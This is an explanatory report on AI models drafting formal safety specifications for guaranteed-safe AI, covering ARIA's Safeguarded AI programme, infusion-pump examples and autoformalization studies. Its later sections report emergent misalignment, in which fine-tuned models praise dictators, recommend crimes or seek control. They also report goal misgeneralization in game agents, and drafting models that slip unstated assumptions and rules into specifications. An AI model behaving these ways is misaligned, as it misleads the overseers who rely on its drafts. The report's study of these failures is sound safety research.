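# AI-drafted safety specifications and the values of the model that drafts them

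## What guaranteed-safe AI proves and what it takes on trust

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for deploying an AI system only if it comes with a mathematical guarantee about its effects. The proposals are modelled on the exceptionally strict certification that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass before use. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named the approach and set out its general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper argues that testing alone gives too little assurance. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof can cover every case, including those no tester tried.

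In guaranteed-safe AI, a proof shows that a system meets a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects of the system are acceptable. People state their wishes in ordinary language, and advocates of the approach expect AI models to help translate them into formulas. A model that does this, a drafting model, has to decide what people meant, including in cases they never considered. If it decides those cases by its own judgment, the guarantee depends on that judgment, and nobody has proved anything about the model's values.

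### From a sentence to a formula

A verifier, the procedure that proves that a system meets its specification, cannot use the requirement "the system must not harm people", although most people would agree to it at once. A proof needs a statement with a definite value in every case that the mathematics allows. This requirement doesn't specify how far down a chain of causes the system's responsibility reaches, how likely an injury has to be before it matters, or what the person's condition should be compared with. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, meaning that there are borderline cases in which people disagree about whether anyone has been harmed.

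One example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which is difficult when the network is a black box.

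In an appendix Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition of harm, and it is instructive how much somebody has to put into it by hand. The starting point is a causal model: a set of variables, with equations that fix the value of each from the values of its causes, so that one can work out what would have happened had some event gone differently. To this they add a utility between 0 and 1 for every outcome, and a default utility, which stands for what is normal in the situation. An event then causes harm if two conditions hold:

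- the actual outcome has a utility below the default;
- some alternative event would have led to an outcome with a higher utility than the actual one.

Suppose a household robot rolls past an old man who has fallen. Lying there unaided has utility 0.3, and prompt help has utility 0.8. If the default is what the man could expect in an empty house, 0.3, the robot has done no harm, because he is no worse off than the default. If the default is what a competent carer would achieve, 0.8, both conditions hold and the robot has harmed him. Nothing in the definition favours either default. Dalrymple and colleagues offer it only as a starting point and describe its use in a complex model of the world as, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

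### World model, specification, verifier

The framework has three components. A policy, written π, is the rule by which an AI system picks its next action from what it has observed and done so far. The planner is the AI system whose plans or programs have to pass verification.

The world model *m* is a mathematical description of how the planner's actions affect the world. It takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set rather than a single distribution lets the modellers represent uncertainty that they cannot assign probabilities to, for instance about how people will behave.

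The safety specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The number is bounded so that a policy can satisfy the specification completely, at which point the pressure to optimise stops. With an open-ended score, that pressure would continue indefinitely.

The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, *m*). A system qualifies as guaranteed safe when the result falls in a permissible range, for example if the probability of a forbidden event is provably below one in a million. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. So people don't need to understand the planner, or even the proof, as long as they trust the checker.

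The guarantee holds inside the world model, which may differ from the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to estimate the effect of this difference. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification over *n* steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand, and about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The framework has no comparable formula for the step from the human sentence to ψ. It does allow a probability distribution over several specifications, which could express doubt about what people meant, but a person or a model would have to supply the weights.

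The formal definition also requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", ideally ones that people have settled by collective deliberation. The verifier does not check whether the specification meets this requirement.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would bring if it succeeded. The right-hand column below, added to their scale for this report, shows where a model's interpretation of the requirement would affect the specification.

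| Level | What serves as the specification | Where a model's reading enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No requirement to read |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a pool of human judges | Nowhere |
| 2 | Ordinary language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | In every verdict |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Nowhere |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks that tie certain human concepts to physical states | In the learned concepts |
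| 5 | A specification composed of parts that AI writes and people audit in full | In the draft, before the audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties, at great effort | Nowhere, unless the writers get help |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Depends on who writes it |

Level 2 is close to the approach many people would naturally take. A requirement such as "do not harm people" stays in English, and a capable language model interprets it to judge each proposed plan. Nobody has to define a default utility, and the model can respond to strange cases as they arise. But the requirement then means whatever the model interprets it to mean. A proof could at most establish that the model will approve the planner's output, and whether that approval is worth anything depends on how a black box interprets the sentence in situations nobody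 has tried.

At level 5 the model interprets in advance and writes the result down as a specification made of parts that fit together, and people audit every part before the planner runs. In the case of the fallen man, a reviewer could see the default utility in the document and object to it. A level 2 interpreter might treat him well or badly without anyone finding out beforehand which. Being able to check in advance is a considerable gain. The drawback is that in a case neither the model nor the auditors foresaw, the written formula still applies, whatever it implies, until somebody changes it.

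Both levels use a model's judgment about what counts as harm, but only level 5 opens that judgment to inspection. The ranking assumes success, so level 5 deserves its high place only if human reviewers can audit the judgment effectively, which is a large assumption.

Level 4 is a mixed case. A formula such as "the probability that the robot injures a person stays below *p*" may be readable, but a neural network decides what "injures" refers to, so readers can't inspect the meaning of the formula's key word.

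### Why machines would write the drafts

People already routinely write specifications for narrow systems by hand. Engineers specify, for example, that a robot will avoid collisions with a given probability, or that a controller will keep a machine within a safe region. Writing them gets harder as systems become more general. An assistant that may do almost anything needs a broad definition of harm, and writing one by hand is level 6, which takes a great deal of skilled labour.

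A measurable stand-in for harm may track people's judgments well in normal conditions but stop tracking them once a planner optimises against it, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. An easy-to-write approximation is therefore not a safe substitute for an accurate specification, and stronger planners need more accurate ones. As AI becomes more capable, demand for long and careful specifications rises without a matching increase in the number of people who can write them.

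Dalrymple and colleagues expect progress in AI to make good specifications easier to obtain. They say models could suggest new specifications, criticise proposed ones, and find cases on which two candidates disagree. Finding such cases may be the most useful of these tasks, because a person who cannot judge a page of formulas can often judge a concrete case.

### ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. Its original plan gave AI the drafting role. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous system act only within agreed limits. Frontier models would build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, then define quantitative safety criteria based on it. He described these frontier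 models as "copilots" of human or nearly human ability, supervised by experts in the relevant field. Teams of people would have to audit the mathematical models, because the whole system's certification depends on them. ARIA has also described AI assistants that help write and review world models and safety specifications.

The plan has since changed twice. In November 2025 ARIA dropped a strand of work that would have funded a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA chose to broaden its toolkit for mathematical assurance instead.

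It later dropped a planned call for projects on power grids, supply chains and similar physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple stays on as technical advisor.

In May 2026 ARIA published a new version of the programme's thesis, which reflects both changes. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million once meant for training models has gone into the tools, and that early international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to understand and audit carefully. Yet she wants mixed teams of people and AI to write them, "moving fluidly between informal intent and formal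 artifacts", so AI would help write the part of the system on which most trust now rests.

This becomes more pressing as proofs get easier to produce. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and for 27 per cent in the proof language Lean. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity projects cites both figures as grounds for optimism, and the rates are already a year old in a fast-moving field. But every task in that benchmark began with a finished specification, so the results show how well models satisfy a specification without showing whether it was the right one.

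### Two links

The case for trusting a guaranteed-safe system depends on two claims. The first is that the planner meets the specification within the world model. The second is that whatever meets the specification is acceptable to people. The first claim matters only because, together with the second and a sound world model, it implies that people can accept what the planner does.

Engineers have long used the term verification for what link A involves and validation for what link B involves. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than a hundred participants, defines verification by the question "did I build the system right?" and validation by "did I build the right system?"

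The intent behind a requirement is whatever the people who stated it would accept or reject, including in cases they did not think of. A faithful specification accepts and rejects exactly the same cases as the intent. Link B requires only a sufficient specification, which accepts nothing the intent forbids but may also reject many cases those people would have accepted. A robot that never leaves its charging station probably satisfies a sufficient specification. Link B is even less demanding when the specification aims only to exclude catastrophes.

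Even so, the verifier cannot prove link B. A proof that everything ψ accepts is acceptable to people would need a second formula defining "acceptable to people". If we had that formula, we would use it as the specification, and the same doubt would arise about it. Proof can help by showing that a long specification implies a shorter one that is easier to judge, but somebody must still judge whether the shorter one matches what people want.

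In link A, a small checker removes the need to trust whoever found the proof. As ARIA puts it in the cybersecurity call, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A dishonest or incompetent prover can waste time, but a sound checker will reject its bad proofs. No such checker exists for drafts of specifications. If a model drafts a bad specification, link A may still succeed, and sooner if the draft is too permissive. Ammann is more cautious. Her thesis assumes that AI agents can help a good deal without blind trust, but she adds that how much they can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are".

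Cybersecurity is a fair test of link B because intent there is about as close to mathematics as it ever gets. One of ARIA's sample targets is a controller for a private network, which must ensure that only authorised devices can learn about and reach the machines that policy permits. "Authorised" has a far clearer meaning than "harmed", yet ARIA warns in the same call that "the specification itself may be incomplete" and that the threat model may omit real attacks. ARIA also deliberately excludes some attacks, such as phishing and compromised suppliers, and estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks does not depend on routes like these.

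ARIA's remedy is a red team, a group of hired attackers. Each project spends six weeks building and proving, and then the red team has a week to break the result. This is sensible engineering, but it is still testing, and the limits of testing motivated the whole approach. Dalrymple himself wrote that people red-teaming AI models "cannot try everything" and that the exercise gives very little assurance about what it didn't cover, which is also true of red-teaming a specification.

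### What a proof does about goal misgeneralization

Dalrymple has claimed that formal proof solves goal misgeneralization, in which a system that behaved well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. For example, a delivery robot might be trained in a district where every customer has a red door. It may have learned to deliver to customers or to red doors, and no test in that district can show which. In a new town, it could skilfully deliver parcels to the wrong houses.

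He argues that such failures are possible whenever people have checked a property in only some of the situations that can arise. Only an argument that covers every situation can rule them out, and mathematics can supply one. This is why he demanded in 2024 a guarantee that covers an infinite family of starting conditions. He made the same point about software in the 2025 interview with ARIA, saying that a program that carries a proof is correct "for all cases – not just test cases".

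For link A he is right, given a sound verifier. The proof does not correct the planner's goal, so the robot may still head for red doors. But if heading for them could breach the specification anywhere in the world model, no valid proof exists and the robot does not go into service. This holds even if the situation that causes the breach is unlike anything in training. Where a full proof is not possible and the verifier instead bounds the probability of failure, the same reasoning holds up to that probability.

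Link B is also a claim about all situations, and there the argument works against him. People can compare what the specification permits with what they would permit in a few hundred cases and find that the two agree. They have then checked only some of the situations that can arise, which is the condition under which he expects failures. Song and colleagues similarly point out that any specification that suits the inputs used in training and testing may still reward unacceptable behaviour in novel circumstances.

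The outcome in the unchecked cases depends partly on the drafting model, which is also a trained system and has learned some sense of what matters from a finite set of examples. Value generalization is how that sense extends to cases unlike the training examples. It may extend roughly as the people who wrote the requirement would want, or it may not, and good drafts for familiar cases are weak evidence either way.

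The example of the fallen man shows how the drafting model's values could enter a proof. A model trained on a lot of writing about care work will probably set the default at 0.8, since carers help people who fall, and every reviewer will accept that. The requirement doesn't specify a default for a man who has told the robot to leave him alone, or for a stranger lying on the pavement outside, so the model has to choose those too. The verifier will prove that the robot complies with whichever numbers the model chooses.

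## How a model turns a vague requirement into a formula

In autoformalization, a model translates ordinary language into formal logic. The formula contains details that the original sentence did not, and the model has to supply them. It can take some from the sentence's context and some from facts about the world, but others require a judgment about what matters.

### One sentence, two exact meanings

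Even a request with no moral content can be ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Language models typically write the first program. A user who wanted the second can specify it by requiring that every number in the result appears exactly once in the original list, and that every number that appears exactly once in the original list is in the result. Both readings are precise, and as Lahiri points out, only the user can say which specification is correct.

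Models don't reliably flag the choices they make when interpreting a vague requirement. According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), they often answer an ambiguous request under one interpretation without mentioning the others. Repeated attempts can reveal how many interpretations there are. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming task whose wording left the treatment of an empty word unclear. Of 30 formal versions, 22 were valid, and these fell into nine groups with different meanings.

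A request to remove duplicates has a language gap because the words have several meanings, and the speaker had one in mind or would pick one at once if asked. A fact gap occurs when the meaning is clear but the formula needs information about the world, which an expert or a measurement can supply. A value gap remains even when everyone agrees about the words and the facts, because somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable or whose interests come first. The finished formula doesn't show which kind of gap a number or condition filled, so a guess about values can look the same as a figure from a textbook.

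### The infusion pump

A patient-controlled analgesia pump delivers an opioid such as morphine to someone in severe pain. It runs a steady background flow into a vein, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. Engineers rarely see real requirements for these pumps because manufacturers keep them confidential. Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) is a realistic mock set for researchers. Two of its goals are in tension: the patient should receive enough of the drug to reduce his pain, but not so much that it harms him or makes him unaware.

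Suppose a hospital gives a drafting model the requirement "the infusion pump must not give a dangerous dose". The model may produce a formula in one pass, but it has to make several separate choices to do so.

The model starts with the requirement and its context, but the formula also depends on whose mistakes the pump should guard against. The University of Minnesota's *Infusion Pump Requirements* (2012) includes the assumption that the physician's prescription is correct. If the hospital assumes the same, a dangerous dose is mainly one that departs from the prescription, and a pump that accurately delivers a lethal prescription meets the requirement. Without that assumption, the pump has to compare the prescription with some independent limit. This is a language gap, and the model could close it by asking the hospital one question.

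A model that doesn't ask what a vague requirement means has to make an assumption. *Know Your Limits* (2026) examines this problem in legal text, including a contract clause that requires a party to return materials within a certain number of days but leaves the number blank. The models' formal versions included assumptions that the text did not support, even though the prompts told the models to make their assumptions explicit. The study concludes that part of the difficulty is deciding which unstated assumptions belong in the formula.

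The model next chooses predicates, the properties and relations that the formula can refer to. "Dose" might mean a single bolus, or all the drug that enters the vein, including the background flow. If it covers only boluses, the formula puts no limit on the background flow. "Dangerous" might describe an amount of drug or the state of the patient, such as slow breathing. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) points out more generally that a sentence determines neither a unique formula nor a unique vocabulary to write it in.

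Facts about the equipment determine much of the formula. A pump on its own can measure how much drug it delivers but not how well the patient is breathing. The Kansas State design allows for separate blood oxygen and pulse monitors that can signal the pump to slow down, so a predicate for slow breathing makes sense only in a hospital that has connected these monitors to the pump.

Then come the conditions and quantifiers, which determine when the rule applies and whether it covers each dose, some doses or all doses together. Here are two drafts, with limits invented for illustration:

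- Draft A: every single dose is at most 10 mg.
- Draft B: in any period of 24 hours, the doses add up to at most 40 mg.

Both drafts are reasonable translations of the sentence. But a pump that gives 10 mg every hour satisfies draft A and delivers 240 mg a day, six times what draft B allows. Draft B permits 40 mg in a single dose, four times the limit in draft A. A pump that meets both limits could still give four doses of 10 mg within a few minutes, so a careful drafter would add a minimum interval between doses. The word "any" in draft B also matters, because a limit on each calendar day would let the pump give 40 mg just before midnight and another 40 mg just after.

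The sentence could mean any of these versions, but pharmacology largely settles the choice. A large dose soon reaches a peak in the body and can make breathing difficult, and smaller doses can accumulate if they come faster than the body clears them. The Kansas State requirements therefore limit the size of a bolus, the time between boluses and the total over a period. Their example setting is 1 mg no more than once every six minutes. At that setting, a patient who pressed the button at every opportunity would receive 240 mg in a day, so the limit on the total is needed too.

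A pump that never delivers the drug satisfies all of these limits, so they could make a sufficient specification but not a faithful one. The goal of relieving pain is not in the original sentence, so a model has to infer it and decide whether to add it.

### Where the numbers come from

The University of Minnesota engineers wrote many of their rules with letters in place of numbers. For instance, the flow rate may not exceed the prescribed rate by a given margin for more than "x seconds in any y hour interval". The letters make clear what somebody still has to decide. A working pump needs actual numbers, and a model will readily supply them.

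Hospitals take the values from a drug library, a table of limits that the pharmacy loads into the pump. The pump manufacturer Hospira (2022) explains in a user manual that a hospital can set its own limits for each drug in each clinical area. Two hospitals with the same pump can therefore define too large a dose differently, and a model can't derive either definition from the sentence alone.

The medical literature doesn't contain one right answer for the model to recall, either. *Acute Pain Management*, an evidence review from the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists, describes "enormous variability" in the bolus sizes, intervals and cumulative limits that studies have used, which it takes as a sign of uncertainty about the ideal settings. Evidence can rule out reckless limits and useless ones, but it leaves a range. Within that range, raising the limit reduces pain but increases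 risk, so choosing a number is partly a value judgment. If the model writes 40 mg, a reader can't tell whether the figure came from a pharmacist, an average over published studies or the model's own degree of caution.

### Exceptions, and the patient who accepts more risk

Some exceptions follow from medical fact. The Hospitalist's *Advantages of PCAs* advises doctors not to routinely start patients on a background flow, except those who already take opioids long term and have built up tolerance. A drafting model with good medical knowledge could add this exception without making a value judgment.

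Exceptions are also hard to write correctly. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested models on a requirement that allows manual override except during two named operating conditions. Only 17 per cent of the models' first attempts were right. The usual mistake was to write an implication in the wrong direction.

Suppose clinicians may exceed a pump's normal dose limit except when the patient's breathing is slow. A model might write "if a clinician asks for a higher dose and breathing is not slow, the pump allows it". In logic, an if-then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. When breathing is slow, the "if" part is false, so the formula is satisfied even if the pump gives the higher dose that the exception was meant to prevent. The correct version is "whenever the pump gives a higher dose, breathing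 is not slow". Many readers would think the two sentences mean the same thing.

No logical skill or medical knowledge settles the next case. ECRI's *Patient-Controlled Analgesic Infusion Pumps* (2015) lists both postoperative and terminally ill patients among the people who typically use these pumps. Imagine that doctors knew the exact probability *p*(*d*) that a daily dose *d* would dangerously slow a given patient's breathing. A draft could then define a dose as dangerous when

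*p*(*d*) > θ,

where θ is the highest acceptable risk. Medicine supplies *p*, but it can't supply θ. A man recovering from a knee operation may want θ to be very low, since his pain will fade within days. A woman with two weeks to live may accept ten times the risk in exchange for a night without pain. She isn't mistaken about any fact, and neither is he.

The model has to handle θ somehow. The Kansas State design has two kinds of limit. A clinician who sees a warning can confirm a dose above a soft limit, but nobody can override a hard limit. If 40 mg is a soft limit, a clinician can listen to the patient and give her more. If it is a hard limit, whoever chose the number has already decided for her. The design also has a maximum total dose, and when the patient reaches it, the pump slows to a trickle that just keeps the vein open, however much pain she is in. A draft could also let each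 patient or each ward set θ. Each of these options assigns the decision to someone, although the original sentence doesn't specify who should make it.

The hospital may never have considered dying patients. If the people who wrote the requirement had surgical patients in mind, they have no settled view on dying ones for the model to look up. The model can try to predict what they would say if asked, or it can substitute its own view, and its training will influence both. Either way, the formula may be the same.

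### Repairing the draft until it parses

Finally, a parser checks whether the formula is valid in the formal language. If it isn't, the model receives the error message and tries again. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, allowed up to five retries in their system for medical devices.

This step should involve no choice about meaning, but it can still change the meaning. A model can remove an error by deleting the clause that caused it. The formal language may also be unable to express the requirement. Hall and Eiers used a logic that describes only the current state of a machine, so a requirement that a blood pump "stops and remains stopped" became a statement about the present moment. Draft A is easy to write in such a logic. Draft B needs a record of the past 24 hours, and the model can't express it unless somebody has provided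 a variable for the running total. The model would then have a reason to choose draft A unrelated to the sentence, the facts or anybody's values.

Rewriting the requirement itself is even riskier. Hall and Eiers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 draft a formula five times for each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, and for 12 of them the drafts were not all equivalent. The system then prompted the model to reword those 12 requirements until its drafts agreed.

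Some of the changes were trivial. Two requirements gave different air limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, and the new wording assigned exactly 200 to the lower range. Other changes affected what the machine has to do. In the original text, the blood pump "cannot be started anymore" after a certain point. In the new version it could not be started or kept running, which adds a duty to stop a pump that is already on. Another requirement was to deliver a drug at the "set rate or set volume", and the rewrite kept only the rate. All 12 requirements ended with drafts that agreed, and the user is shown the new wording for review. But agreement was the goal of the rewriting, and a model can reach it by settling on one reading even if the original writers meant another.

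### How faithful single drafts are

Three studies from 2026 measured how often models translate a requirement correctly. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, used 541 tasks, each a sentence about what a piece of Java code should do. The code came from 22 classes that store collections of data, such as lists and queues. They compared the strongest models on a random subset of 96 tasks. Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times, producing 450 formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, started from free-form descriptions of three robot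 scenarios: coffee delivery, guided transport and a factory line.

| Study | What counted as correct | First drafts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Logical equivalence to an existing formal assertion | Claude Opus 4.8: 91%; GPT-5.5: 89%; GPT-oss: 77% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | The researchers' judgment, with their own formulas as a guide | GPT-5.2: 83%; Gemini 3 Pro: 81%; Claude Opus 4.5: 75%; GPT-5 mini: 63% |
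| Tagliaferro and colleagues | A match with the researchers' formulas, or a model's verdict that the two were equivalent | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 78% |

Newer models have replaced all the strongest ones in the table, so today's rates are probably higher. The figures also come from different tasks, so they can't be compared directly. The kinds of mistake are more likely to last than the percentages.

A parser would have caught few of the mistakes. In the robot study, 69 of 72 formulas compiled, but only 56 were correct. Among the wrong formulas in their own test, Newcomb and Ochoa counted 32 cases where part of the requirement was missing, 23 where the formula could be true while the system violated the requirement, and only two syntax errors. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) also measures a gap between compiling and being faithful, for statements in Lean.

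The models did well whenever a requirement had a clear structure, such as "if this happens, do that until something else happens", even if it was long. They did badly on exclusions and on rules that treat people differently. Under one requirement, only the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen. Just 27 per cent of first attempts at it were right, and the wrong ones often covered the speaker but left out the listeners. Safety rules often have this form. For example, if only the patient may press the pump's button, a draft that covers the patient but leaves out visitors misses the rule's purpose.

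Liu and colleagues' higher scores come from material that was easier in one important respect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the English sentences by describing existing formal assertions, so each sentence was certain to have a formula behind it. The hospital's sentence has no existing formula. One of the researchers, who could also see the formal answers, wrote another 39 sentences by hand. The open model GPT-oss got 74 per cent of these right at the first attempt, compared with 85 per cent on the main set of 416.

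The same model scored only 55 per cent on 66 sentences that deliberately described the code wrongly. The researchers suspect that it is biased towards assertions that look valid, which would be a serious fault in a drafter of safety specifications. A requirement has to state what a system should do even when the system does something else. If a pump's software wrongly allowed 240 mg a day, a model with this bias might write that limit into the specification.

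Tagliaferro and colleagues' 78 per cent covers only the last stage, translation. The model first had to extract individual requirements from the description and filter out those that the target language couldn't express. The researchers tested each stage separately with correct input, so errors did not carry over from one stage to the next. At the extraction stage, the model missed 28 of the 71 requirements that the researchers had written down. It also added some that nobody had stated, such as a safe following distance between the robot and a person. Many people would welcome that rule, but it came from the model's general assumptions about how a robot should behave.

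None of the requirements these studies describe tests a value judgment. The Java sentences are about the contents of lists and queues. Newcomb and Ochoa discuss control modes, failed connections and who may speak on a call. The robot study filters out "qualitative design intentions" before translation, which would probably remove a wish that the robot not make people uncomfortable.

The omission is understandable because all three studies score drafts against an answer the researchers consider correct. This method works for a language gap once someone has said what the sentence means, and for a fact gap once someone has looked up the fact. To score a draft for the dying patient, the researchers would first have to decide whose θ to treat as correct.

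## How a model's training shows in the choices it makes

Everything a model writes draws on its training, including the θ it picks for a dying patient without asking anyone. The narrower claim that matters for guaranteed-safe AI is that two models may draft familiar requirements equally well and still fill the same value gap differently, because each has learned something different about what matters. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, mostly in games, chat answers and grading, and only occasionally in anything resembling a formal specification.

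### The agent that ran to the right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on a video game called CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

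An agent that only runs right will still hit many coins by accident, so its score can mislead. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found signs in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

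When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to teach an agent to find them anywhere. But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position, whereas the developer of a drafting model would have to know in advance which case was missing from its training, such as dying patients.

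Another of the 2021 experiments is closer to a value gap. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Its training reward had favoured neither colour nor shape, but it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This preference, which nobody had chosen, came from the way the network learns.

These were small networks with no language and no concept of what their designers wanted. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about people's purposes and might infer that the goal was to reach the coin. The experiments therefore show that good behaviour in training can leave a goal undetermined, but not how often this happens in a model that drafts specifications.

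### Narrow training, broad change

Emergent misalignment is evidence from language models themselves. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model, that is, training it further on a small set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the training set held 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and that the model afterwards sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. The code in the teaching version was nearly the same, so the code alone can't explain the difference.

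The rate of bad answers depended on the questions and the model. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20 per cent on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives reported rates of roughly 20 per cent for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

Later studies found the same kind of spread with other training methods and data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers in a narrow field. The data need not be harmful. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on outdated names for birds shifted a model's apparent identity. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that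 people had posted on a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too.

The type of training data also affects how a model's behaviour changes. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), earlier work found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice gave directly harmful recommendations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that some questions drew much worse answers than others, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted between 20 and 50 per cent of this variation. A fine-tuned drafting model might therefore handle most requirements as before but treat a few differently, and a reviewer who checks only a sample could easily miss those few.

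Researchers still disagree about the cause. Nadaf proposes that a model already contains a representation of a reckless speaker, and that narrow training strengthens it. Blocking this representation throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model without the bad training raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent. But blocking it also removed the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, and all the tests used one model of 14 billion parameters. In that model, the teaching-material control didn't work as it had for Betley and colleagues. Training on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 to 8 per cent for the educational version.

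This matters for drafting because developers who want a good drafting model will probably fine-tune it on formulas, proofs and code. If the specifications in that material are careless, the model could learn carelessness as a general trait. However, these studies scored answers to open questions, not formulas, and their measure is coarse. Nadaf uses Betley and colleagues' method, which counts an answer as misaligned only if a judge model rates its alignment below 30 out of 100. Praise for a dictator scores that low, but a daily dose limit of 60 mg where a cautious pharmacist would write 40 mg probably would not.

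### One document, several readings

The experiments so far deliberately changed a model's training. Commercial models already differ in their training, and the best evidence of how this affects the way they interpret written principles comes from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a project that included Anthropic researchers. A model spec is a document in ordinary language that sets out how a developer wants its models to behave.

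The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew random pairs from it and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, for example, a user wants a thrilling story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Most of the models disagreed on over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests. OpenAI's five models often disagreed with each other, even though OpenAI trains them all to follow the same spec.

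In one part of the study, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did a task close to drafting: each received the full text of OpenAI's spec and judged whether 5,000 answers complied with it. Claude flagged 48 per cent of the answers as violations or as ambiguous, Gemini 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.42.

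The disagreements look like differences in interpretation rather than mistakes. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 judged that this complied with the spec because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories breached the requirement of factual accuracy. Whether a robot harms a fallen man by rolling past him also depends on whether an omission can break a rule.

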